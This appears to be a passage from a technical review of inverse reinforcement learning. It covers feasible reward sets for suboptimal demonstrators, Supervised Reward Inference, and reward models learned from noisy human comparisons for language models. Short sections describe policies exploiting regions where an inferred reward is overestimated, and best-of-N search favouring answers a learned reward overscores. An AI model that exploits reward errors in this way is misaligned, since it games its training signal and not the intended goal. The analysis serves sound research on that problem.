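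A smaller set of rewards does not take less data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues let the learner query any state and action, and each query reveals where the action leads and what every expert would do in that state. To estimate the whole set to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at least on the order of

SA·(S + log 1/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

queries in the hardest environments with S states and A actions. This is the cost of learning from the optimal expert alone, and the other experts don't reduce it. They can add a second requirement of the order of

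q²·S·log(1/δ) / (ε²·p),  with q = ξ/p,

where ξ is now the largest limit and p is the smallest probability with which any suboptimal expert takes an action she uses. Poiani and colleagues prove this second bound for q below 1. The learner has to estimate the probabilities of rare actions, because small errors in them move the boundary of the set.

Querying every state and action equally often is enough. If q is at most 1, the number of queries this takes matches the larger of the two lower bounds, apart from constants and logarithms. Assuming similar constants, with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the second bound exceeds the first only if p is below about 0.00007, so few extra queries are usually needed.

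If q is larger than 1, the guarantee requires up to q² times as many queries. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and the rarest action has a probability of 10%, q is 5 and the guarantee requires up to 25 times as many. Poiani and colleagues don't know whether the extra queries are necessary or only a product of their proof.

### Doing without the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert and rely on the limits alone. They describe a policy by d, the share of its discounted time that it spends on each pair of state and action, so its expected return per unit of time is r·d. To fix the scale, they consider only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs. If demonstrator k has limit εₖ, a reward r is feasible when

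r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

for every policy d that the environment allows. Each of these constraints is linear in r. There are far too many policies to list, but the same condition holds if we can find a number v(s) for every state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ·(expected v of the next state) for every action a, and

(1 − γ)·(average v over starting states) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k.

The first line forces v to be at least as high as the best achievable return from each state. The second line compares each demonstrator with that best return. A standard linear-programming solver can handle both. The limit applies to the average over starting states, so it can be smaller than one of Poiani and colleagues' limits, which must hold even in a demonstrator's worst state.

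In this example, which is again the author's own, two flawed walkers replace the optimal one. The first takes the detour on 90% of her trips and has a declared limit of 0.9. The second takes it on only 20% and has a limit of 2.8. The true penalty is still 5.

| Penalty for the rug | First walker's gap | Second walker's gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Excluded by the first walker's limit |
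| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Kept |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.4 | Kept |
| 10 | 0.8 | 6.4 | Excluded by the second walker's limit |

The first walker's behavior is consistent with any penalty from 1 to 11, and the second's with any penalty from 0 to 5.5. Only penalties from 1 to 5.5 are consistent with both. Because a reward has to satisfy every limit separately, combining two demonstrators can't exclude a reward that is consistent with each of them. It does exclude both wrong answers in the table, since the first walker rules out 0 and the second rules out 10.

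### When another demonstrator helps

The feasible set never grows as demonstrators join, because each one only adds constraints. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if and only if the new demonstrator's gap exceeds her limit under at least one reward in the existing set.

Suppose a third walker picks her route by tossing a coin. Among the remaining penalties, her gap is largest at 5.5, where it is 1.75, so a limit of 1.75 or more excludes none of them. Her true gap is 1.5, so a limit is both correct and useful only if it is at least 1.5 and below 1.75. A poor demonstrator like her can therefore help, but only if the size of her gap is known quite precisely.

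Checking this condition means searching the whole set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test based on coverage. The set is certain to shrink if

ε′ < α / |Z|,

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's limit, Z is the set of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of her time that the new demonstrator spends outside it. The reasoning uses one particular reward, which pays the same amount, 1/|Z|, for every pair already visited and nothing elsewhere. It makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so their limits can't exclude it, while the new demonstrator loses α/|Z|. With 50 visited pairs and 20% of her time elsewhere, her limit has to be below 0.004. This looks severe partly because the rewards sum to 1, which makes each of them small.

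### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest gap that the truly optimal policy has under any reward still in the set. In the example with two walkers, the optimal policy always takes the detour. Under the worst remaining penalty, which is 1, the straight route would return 5 and the detour 4, so the error is 1. A small error means that no remaining reward strongly contradicts optimal behaviour, but some remaining rewards may still be uninformative. A constant reward, for example, has an error of 0.

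Their first theorem bounds the error by closeness to optimal behaviour:

error ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε.

Here d* describes the optimal policy, d describes any demonstrator or weighted average of demonstrators, and ε is the corresponding limit or average limit. The norm adds up the differences in time spent on each pair. If one demonstrator spends 5% of her time differently from the optimal policy and has a limit of 0.02, the norm is 0.1 and the error is at most 0.12. Poor demonstrators elsewhere in the dataset don't weaken this guarantee, because the learner can use whichever average gives the lowest bound.

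The second theorem is for groups in which nobody is close to optimal. Call a reward wrong if the optimal policy's gap under it is more than δ, and acceptable if the optimal policy is optimal under it. The theorem guarantees an error of at most δ if every wrong reward has an acceptable reward and a demonstrator k for which

- her gap under the acceptable reward lies between εₖ − δ and εₖ, so her limit is nearly tight;
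- the optimal policy's lead over her is larger under the wrong reward than under the acceptable one.

Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's gap is the optimal policy's gap plus that policy's lead over her. The optimal policy's gap is more than δ and its lead is more than εₖ − δ, so her gap exceeds her limit of εₖ, which rules out the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues add that a finite number of demonstrators is enough if the condition also holds for rewards at the boundary.

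The second condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. No demonstrator can meet it under a reward that is positive only for an action the optimal policy never takes, because the optimal policy then gets zero reward and can't have a lead over any demonstrator (this check is the author's own). The theorem therefore can't guarantee an error smaller than the optimal policy's gap under such a reward. For a single choice between two actions, that gap is 1, the largest possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The limits may still exclude such a reward, because a demonstrator who also avoids the action has a large gap under it, so the method can do better than the theorem guarantees.

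### When the majority is wrong

Kim and colleagues construct two cases in which other methods keep a constant error even though the bound from the first theorem can be made arbitrarily small. In the case where likelihood methods fail, one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions, and many bad ones always take the worse. Suppose the good demonstrator is right 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. The bad ones have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing, so their number doesn't matter. Under the good demonstrator's limit, the worse action can appear better by at most about 0.01.

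In a Boltzmann model with a fixed β for each person, every bad demonstrator adds some evidence for the worse action. If β is 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for each bad one, 22 bad demonstrators are enough to make the best-fitting reward at least 0.5 higher for the worse action (the author's arithmetic). Collecting more choices from each demonstrator in the same proportions does not change this result.

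That model is simpler than IRLEED, which estimates each demonstrator's β and could explain the bad demonstrators by a shared bias. But IRLEED's penalty on biases pulls its shared reward towards the average of what the demonstrators seem to want, so a large enough majority of bad demonstrators would probably distort that reward as well.

The three-action example from the last section counts against ranking methods because two of the three comparisons favour an action that is not the best. The feasible set gives the right answer there because one demonstrator has a declared limit of zero, which marks her as optimal. In both examples, the learner is given information in advance about whom to trust. The examples show that correct limits can protect against a misleading majority.

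### A grid with portals

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 one-way portals. A demonstrator who does not know about a portal walks as if it were not there. In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knows them all and is optimal. In the other version, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal, so adding demonstrators increases the number of portals covered but not the demonstrators' skill. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps.

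The table shows the optimal policy's gap under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows show that twenty people who each know one portal provide nearly enough information to learn a reward that agrees with someone who knows all 20, but only if the method doesn't average in each person's ignorance of the other portals. For maximum entropy, 20 times as much data made almost no difference.

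Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement from coverage to their second theorem, but the theorem can't explain the size of the improvement. A policy can stay on one cell of the grid indefinitely. A reward for staying on a cell near the middle gives the optimal policy a gap of about 0.6 (calculated for this report), so the theorem can't guarantee a smaller gap. Also, the reported gap of 0.043 is for one chosen reward, whereas the theorems concern the worst reward in the set.

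The method chooses that reward by maximising the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that must be known or assumed to be much worse. This rules out constant rewards, but it also gives the method information that the maximum-entropy learner did not have. Both learners treated everyone as equally skilled, with a limit of 0.1 and β = 1 for every demonstrator. The experiment therefore did not test whether limits that reflect each person's skill improve the result. It also did not include IRLEED, which would have estimated the differences in skill.

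### Demonstrators who each know one tool

The second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one of the five tools and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. After the model was trained on 2,000 questions, the test compared its scores for two answers to each of 200 new questions, the correct answer and a copy with one wrong tool name.

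The feasible-set method gave the correct answer the higher score 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The likelihood method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward. They attribute this to the method fitting the combined data, in which most tool calls are wrong.

Because this version uses a neural network, it replaces the strict constraints with penalties for breaking them. It also compares the demonstrators with a baseline answer in which every tool is "unknown". This is the same mistake the demonstrators make, so the comparison identifies the calls they got right. Even with this help, the model preferred the wrong answer on a quarter of the questions. Real demonstrators also make mistakes that nobody has labelled in advance.

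### Where the limits would come from

Poiani and colleagues show that one can sometimes declare a limit on a suboptimality gap without knowing the reward, even though the gap is an amount of reward. They derive limits that hold for every reward between 0 and 1 if someone knows how the demonstrator differs from an optimal one. The table shows the limits their formulas give for γ = 0.9, where no gap can exceed 10.

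| What is different about the demonstrator | Formula for the limit | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She uses discount factor γ′ | 2·\|γ − γ′\| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) | γ′ = 0.89 | 1.8 |
| Her action probabilities differ from the optimal ones by at most x in total in any state | x / (1 − γ) | x = 0.1 | 1 |
| She plans for an environment whose transition probabilities differ by at most x in total for any action | 2γx / (1 − γ)² | x = 0.1 | 18 |

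The last limit is useless because it is larger than any possible gap. The formula for action probabilities also assumes that someone can compare the demonstrator with an optimal policy, which is impossible in Kim and colleagues' setting.

Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. But measuring that performance requires some independent evidence of what counts as good behaviour, such as a few trusted comparisons. They acknowledge that finding a more principled method is an open problem.

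Limits that are too tight can remove the true reward from the set, whereas limits that are too loose only leave more rewards in it. If someone declares a limit of 1.6 for the second walker, whose true gap is 2.4, the penalty can be at most 4, which rules out the correct value of 5. The learner gets no sign of the error, because a penalty of 2 makes both routes equally good, so every walker's gap is 0 and any limits are satisfied. Tightening the limits further pushes the inferred penalty towards 2, so the learner infers that the walkers hardly care which route they take. A constant reward likewise satisfies any limits in Kim and colleagues' general method, so their feasible set is never empty, however wrong the limits are.

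Adding demonstrators increases the risk of excluding the true reward, which a single wrong limit can do. If each of 20 limits has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all 20 are correct only 36% of the time. Replacing strict limits with penalties makes a single mistake less damaging, but it also lets a large group of poor demonstrators influence the result again.

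## Learning the link from behaviour to reward: Supervised Reward Inference

The feasible-set methods require someone to specify how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, which people seldom know. It may be easier to observe the same kind of demonstrator pursuing goals that the experimenter already knows. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to train a neural network to predict reward from behaviour. The known rewards provide the information that, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone cannot provide.

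### From trajectories to a reward

Most of the methods so far assume a behaviour model and search for the reward that best explains the demonstrations under it. Supervised Reward Inference (SRI) instead uses examples to learn how to infer reward from behaviour, without assuming a behaviour model. Its training data come from many tasks in the same environment, each with its own known reward function. For each task, the experimenter collects some trajectories and, separately, a set of states labelled with their rewards.

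SRI uses two networks. The first, f, turns a set of trajectories into a list of numbers that describes the task. The second, g, takes that description and a state s and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s))²

over the labelled states of all the tasks, where τ₁ to τ_N are trajectories from the task and r is its true reward. Given trajectories from a demonstrator whose reward nobody knows, the trained networks provide a reward for every state, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy.

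The labelled states don't have to appear in the trajectories. A demonstrator who never gets near the goal can still indicate where it is, as long as the labels cover the states that the new policy will visit.

### Invertible errors and lost information

The example of the walkers with muddy shoes shows how much a network could learn from different kinds of mistakes (the example and its numbers are the author's own). Suppose crossing the rug has no penalty in half of the training tasks and a penalty of 6 in the other half. The detour always returns 4, while the straight route returns 6 without the penalty and 0 with it. The network minimises squared error by predicting the average penalty given the observed behaviour, with each possible penalty weighted by its probability given that behaviour. The learner sees one trip and takes the route that is better under the predicted penalty.

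| Demonstrator | Her average return | Predicted penalty | Learner's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better route | 5 | 0 or 6, always correct | 5 |
| Always takes the worse route | 2 | 0 or 6, always correct | 5 |
| Always goes straight, because the room is dark | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Takes the better route 60% of the time | 3.8 | 2.4 or 3.6 | 4 |

The walker who always takes the worse route earns the least reward, but the learner does as well with her demonstrations as with the perfect walker's. She takes a different route under each penalty, so the network can learn which penalty each route indicates. The walker in the dark does the same thing under both penalties, so her trajectories contain no information about which one is true, and the network predicts the average of its training tasks.

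More trips help only with the walker who is right 60% of the time. After 101 of her trips, the learner averages about 4.9. With the walker in the dark, its average stays at 4 however many trips it watches. An error rate of 60% would be as informative as one of 40%, because the learner can tell from the training tasks whether the walker's more frequent choice is the right one. It can't tell this from the choices alone, as an earlier section explained.

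Behaviour without mistakes can also lose information about the reward. For example, the rational demonstrator on Chan and colleagues' grid backed away from the hole whatever the rewards were.

### What unlimited training data would achieve

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, SRI's predictions approach the best estimate possible from the behaviour. This estimate is each state's average reward over all the reward functions that could have led to the trajectories, with each function weighted by its probability. The returns of policies trained on the predictions approach the highest expected return achievable from the same trajectories.

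The proof has three steps. First, the predictions converge to the best estimate in all states at once, not just on average. Second, the average reward is the right thing to optimise. A return is a sum of rewards, so a policy's return under the average reward equals its average return over the possible rewards. Third, if the predicted reward is within δ of the best estimate in every state, the policy trained on it loses at most

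2δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

The theorem allows any kind of behaviour, even behaviour unrelated to the task, for which the best estimate is the average reward over the training tasks. The demonstrators whose rewards SRI infers must come from the same distribution as those in the training data. The labelled states must cover the whole state space, and the network must be able to represent the best estimate, which has to vary continuously from state to state. Training must also find the parameters with the lowest loss, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. The theorem does not show how many tasks are enough.

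### A robot arm and misleading demonstrations

The experiments used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the reach task, the robot has to move its hand to a goal, and in the pick-place task, it has to carry an object to the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues chose the goals at random and generated the demonstrations with scripted controllers.

| Demonstration | What the hand does | Number per task |
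|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Reaches for the goal for 150 steps, but at each step heads for a random place with probability ε | 100 |
| Shifted goal | Reaches for a point that differs from the goal by a fixed rule | 1 |
| Circling | Circles the mirror image of the goal for 250 steps | 10 |
| Gesture | Starts at a random place above the table and reaches towards the goal for 50 steps | 100 |

They measured how much closer the hand or object was to the goal than at the start, averaged over the whole run. A score of 0 means no closer and 1 means at the goal. Even an excellent policy scores below 1, because reaching the goal takes time.

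The gestures were for pick-place tasks but did not include performing them. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, SRI's policies scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for policies trained on the true reward. The standard error over 30 trials was 0.051. That is about what we would see if three trials had failed completely and the rest had matched the policies trained on the true reward (the author's own estimate), so the inferred reward may usually be very good and occasionally useless.

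GAIL, AIRL and behavioural cloning all scored −0.001. They had only the gestures for the current task and none of the labelled tasks. The comparison therefore shows that copying a gesture doesn't move the object, but it gives little evidence of which method uses its data better.

The shifted goals were a direct test of invertible errors. The hand reached for the point

o + α(goal − o),

where o is a fixed point on the table. At α = 1 it reaches for the goal, and at α = −1 for the mirror image on the other side of o. SRI's policies stayed close to optimal whatever the shift, from a single demonstration, while the scores of the imitation methods dropped to zero as the shift grew. The rule is easy to undo by subtracting o and dividing by α. As α approaches 0, however, this division magnifies small errors. At α = 0.1, a mistake of one centimetre in reading where the hand went becomes ten centimetres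 in the goal, and at α = 0 the hand goes to o whatever the goal, so the information is gone (the author's own observation).

Noise did more harm. When Schwarzer and colleagues added random steps to short reaching movements, SRI started near the level of the true reward and got worse as ε rose, though its performance fell less than that of the imitation methods. At ε = 1 the demonstrations are pure noise, so no method can find the goal.

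### More tasks, more labels or more demonstrations

Schwarzer and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using the circling demonstrations. The hand can't always reach the far side of its circle, so averaging its positions does not give the centre, and the network has to learn a more complicated rule. The table shows the average scores.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
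|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

On the reach task, training on 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each led to a higher score than training on 80 tasks with 10,000 labels each, despite using less than a sixth as many labels in total. The network can learn from a new task how the demonstrator behaves under another reward function, whereas extra labels only add information about a reward function that is already in the data. Labels are also easy to produce when a computer can calculate the reward. Demonstrations are harder to collect, and 1,280 tasks with ten demonstrations each require 12,800 of them.

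The pick-place score for 320 tasks fell from 0.77 to 0.71 when the number of labels rose tenfold. The drop may be due to chance, because the standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.06. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute it to the size of the network and report that larger networks improved steadily with more data. They also say that 8,000 labelled states are enough to learn a reasonable reward function on the reach task, but that description is too favourable for a score of 0.50.

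A variant of SRI predicts the position of the goal instead of a reward and leaves the movement to Meta-World's own controller. With only 80 tasks, it scored 0.93 on reach and 0.76 on pick-place, which suggests that the small datasets already contained enough information about the demonstrator. SRI's low scores with 80 tasks therefore come mostly from the difficulty of learning a reward accurate enough to train on. Small errors in a reward can make a completely different policy optimal, which is worse than the slightly wrong movement that results from a small error in the goal's position. But the variant requires someone to know in advance that a position fully describes the goal, and to have a controller that can act on it.

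Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations per task in noisy reaching with ε = 0.87. SRI performed well even with a single demonstration, and better than the imitation methods at every number. In one demonstration, about 20 of the 150 steps head for the goal and the rest go in random directions, which partly cancel out. Further demonstrations can average away this kind of error. With a shifted goal, however, a second demonstration from the same starting point would be identical to the first.

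### When a policy exploits the gaps

The labelled states came from a hand that moved to random places while opening and closing its gripper. For pick-place tasks, 20% came from a competent controller that carried the object to random positions. Schwarzer and colleagues shuffled these states between tasks so that they did not reveal the goal.

Supervised Reward Inference found that a policy could exploit the inferred reward if the labelled states missed any region the policy might explore. Training makes the reward predictions accurate where there are labels, but reinforcement learning searches for high predictions anywhere. As a made-up example, suppose one in a thousand labelled states lies in a corner of the workspace, and the network overestimates the reward there by 2. This adds only 0.004 to the average squared error, so training does little to correct it. A policy that finds the corner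 can stay there and collect the extra 2 in predicted reward at every step.

In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, the same thing happened because the original agent had stayed out of one room. With SRI, better demonstrators would not help because they don't supply the labels. The experimenter has to choose states that cover the region.

The pick-place task caused problems even on labelled states. The reward jumped by 5 when the object reached the goal and changed by much smaller amounts as the hand approached and grasped it. A network too small to fit both reduced its error most by fitting the jump, and the resulting policies often failed to grasp the object, so they never got near the larger reward. Schwarzer and colleagues partly countered this by raising the share of pick-place states from 5% to 20% during training. They also suggest, but did not test, favouring policies that stay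 close to the labelled states and labelling new states that the policy visits.

### Learning the demonstrator's planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) had already used known rewards in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a value iteration network on 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards to predict a demonstrator's policy from the reward. This kind of network imitates the Bellman update but can learn to get parts of it wrong in the way the demonstrator does. To infer the reward in each of 1,000 other gridworlds, they kept the network fixed and gradually adjusted a guessed reward until the network's output matched the demonstrator's policy.

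A second version of the method does not need known rewards. It first trains the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. This assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. Without the initial training, the average score fell from 86% to 3%.

One simulated demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw her own temptations. Another saw only nearby rewards. Of the last two, one overestimated and one underestimated the chance that a move would go as planned. Each demonstrator also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return. The author calculated each group's average from their results.

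| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts out optimal, no known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the demonstrator's biases helps, but that using an approximate planner hurts more than the learning helps. This is true for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner performed best even though its assumptions were wrong for most of them. When the demonstrators were noisy, the exact planner did far worse than either learned planner.

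Noise helped the network trained on known rewards infer what most of the demonstrators were rewarded for. Shah and colleagues gave the network the full policy, with the exact probability of every action in every state, so it didn't have to estimate these probabilities from a sample. When the probabilities are known, noise can reveal how much better one action is than another, as in Chan and colleagues' proofs.

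In the journal version of *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran SRI on the same benchmark and reported near-ceiling performance. They replaced the trajectories with the demonstrator's full policy and trained a network to predict a map of rewards from its action probabilities. They again used 7,000 tasks with known rewards, but set aside 2,000 to decide when to stop training. SRI avoids the earlier method's weak point, which was having to imitate a planner and then search for a reward that reproduces the policy. The benchmark tests how well a method infers rewards from behaviour with systematic mistakes when data on each demonstrator are unlimited, so it doesn't show how many trajectories SRI would need.

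### Known rewards and stable behaviour

All these demonstrators were simulated. Known rewards are harder to obtain for real people. An experimenter can assign goals and record how people pursue them, as Ghosal and colleagues did with seven people. Where no one can write the reward down, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest observing everyday behaviour and having people label the goals or rewards. But the reason to use demonstrations is that rewards are hard to specify. If people can also label enough states accurately on the new task, there is little benefit in inferring the reward from behaviour. SRI makes most sense when one set of labelled tasks takes a lot of work to collect but can be used for many later demonstrators.

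These later demonstrators also have to behave like those in the training data. Suppose a learner trains on walkers who take the better route 40% of the time and then observes one who takes it 60% of the time (again the author's own example). It interprets her choices backwards, and after 101 trips its average return is about 2.1, compared with 4 if it ignored her. If the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds of walker, their choices give no information about the penalty, because every record is equally likely with and without it. More trips on one task can't fix this. The learner would need a way to tell the two kinds of walker apart, such as a record of each walker on a task whose reward it knows.

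Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that a person has the same bias across many tasks, since people may rely on habits specific to each kind of task. Behaviour can change even within one task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that collects demonstrations without guidance, then collects more after directing the person's attention to features of the task that the first set left unclear. It uses a different rationality coefficient for each set, because people attend to different things before and after the guidance. A network trained only on unguided demonstrations could infer the wrong reward from guided ones.

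Methods without known rewards have to assume more about the demonstrator. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, and learns how uncertain that reward is. It needs no labelled tasks, but it treats the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. If she always reached for the mirror image of the goal, a Boltzmann-rational model of her would infer that the mirror image was the goal, and more demonstrations would only increase its confidence in that error.

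## Language models: noisy comparisons and flawed demonstrations

A person who writes an answer for a language model to copy is a demonstrator too. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and the result of each action is certain. As Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, only the reward is missing, so developers must infer it from what people write or from how they judge a model's answers.

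Developers rely heavily on comparative judgements. According to Sun and van der Schaar, one practical reason is that most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training minimises the average of

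−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where people preferred y⁺ to y⁻. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with whole answers in place of T-REX's segments. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

When a demonstration is a single written answer, the learner has to assume which other answers the writer considered and could have produced. A comparison records both options, and neither has to be good. Scores learned from comparisons still have no absolute level, because adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. This doesn't affect the choice between answers to that prompt, but it means a score can't show whether the best answer is good.

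Often only the order of the answers matters. For such cases, Sun and van der Schaar describe an alternative that trains an ordinary classifier, using every preferred answer as a positive example and every rejected one as a negative. They report that it often does better than the Bradley–Terry model when the judgements are noisy or ambiguous.

### What a randomly flipped label costs

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give a simple rule for noisy labels. If each of D labels is flipped with probability η, the dataset is worth about as much as

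D·(1 − 2η)²

clean labels. The last column of the table applies the rule to a target of 10,000 clean labels.

| Flipped labels | Value left | Labels needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 64% | 15,625 |
| 25% | 25% | 40,000 |
| 40% | 4% | 250,000 |

The square comes from how variance scales. If the two labels are +1 and −1, a true +1 appears as +1 with probability 1 − η and as −1 with probability η, so its average is 1 − 2η. Dividing by 1 − 2η restores the right average but multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2η)², so the learner needs that many times as much data to average out the extra variance. This is why the nearly random demonstrator in an earlier section had to make hundreds of times as many choices as a careful one to show which of two options was better.

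The paper is about the text used to pretrain language models, and it approximates the rule by (1 − η)². This greatly overstates the remaining value (the author's own check), putting it at 81% with 10% flips and 56% with 25%.

Subramanyam and colleagues derive the rule for two-label classification, assuming that every example's label is equally likely to be flipped. Human comparisons violate this assumption in two ways.

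People make more mistakes when two answers are almost equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those mistakes are informative, like the noisy choices in an earlier section. Sun and van der Schaar describe methods that choose pairs to show people based on how much each pair would reveal about the reward. For a given difference in features, a pair reveals most when people are equally likely to prefer either answer. The rule would give the label for such a pair no value, because the label is random.

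The rule also doesn't cover systematic error. Suppose the shorter answer is better in a tenth of all pairs, but annotators always choose the longer one. One label in ten is then wrong, and the rule would treat the data as being as useful as a clean set 64% of the size. But a reward model that learns to prefer length fits every label perfectly, and more comparisons from the same annotators only strengthen that preference.

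Even with randomly flipped labels, the rule describes how well a model learns to classify, but a policy trained on the learned reward can still do badly, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tests.

### How reward grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much a language model's answers improve as the reward model learns from more comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard of quality. It chose between pairs of answers, and they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on those choices.

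The comparisons covered 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers for each. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons and the largest 300,000. In the noisy version, the experimenters drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels came out reversed.

Aouad and colleagues tested each learned reward on 128 new prompts, generating 8,192 answers to each and using the learned reward to pick the best of N. Chakraborty and Ma's result on returning several answers relied on a reliable judge to pick the best one, but here the judge is the imperfect reward model. As N grows, the search is more likely to find an answer that the learned reward scores too highly. For each dataset, Aouad and colleagues therefore recorded the highest average gain at any N, as measured by the 70B model.

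This peak gain closely followed

gain = a + b·√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each setting. For the 0.6B model with clean labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M.

The curve flattens quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 6,000 yields 41% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 (this and the next calculation are the author's own). If the same curve continued, repeating that total improvement would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many as in the largest dataset.

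Aouad and colleagues explain the square root and the logarithm with a simple model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2·log m), so each further gain takes many more draws. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the learner knows nothing about the quality of the rest. They prove that the gain can't exceed

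σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how far the optimised policy may move from the original one, measured by KL divergence. Picking the best of N corresponds to about log N − 1 when N is large, so the best of 8,192 uses a K of about 8.

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. More comparisons don't raise the limit if K is small, and searching harder doesn't raise it if M is small and can even lower the true reward. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in proportion to log(pM).

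Random noise leaves this upper limit unchanged. A learner can come close to it by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers and scoring each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Errors average out because each answer is compared with many others. With few comparisons, noise reduces the guaranteed gain, but the reduction becomes negligible as M grows.

We can estimate the delay by combining this curve with the rule for flipped labels. With 33.6% of labels flipped, 300,000 comparisons are about as informative as 32,000 clean ones, so we would lose roughly a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Bradley–Terry noise mostly flips labels on close pairs.

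The experiments support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. Over the range tested, √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape. With the 0.6B model, the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%). √(log M) fitted better for the larger models when the labels were clean.

Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from covering more prompts rather than from having more comparisons. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve. They also used the 70B model's scores to find the best N, which a developer with only the learned reward could not do.

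All the noise in this study was random by design. The study treated the 70B model's judgments as correct even where they were wrong about people's preferences, so its results contain no evidence about systematic errors in that standard.

### Learning a reward from written answers

Fine-tuning a language model on written answers is behavioural cloning, so the model's errors can build up as it continues from its own text. Sun and van der Schaar cite a theorem that bounds the number of mistakes in an answer of T tokens. If the model errs with probability ε per token on the demonstrator's text, the bound grows like T²ε. If the demonstrator also corrects text that the model has written, the bound grows only like Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

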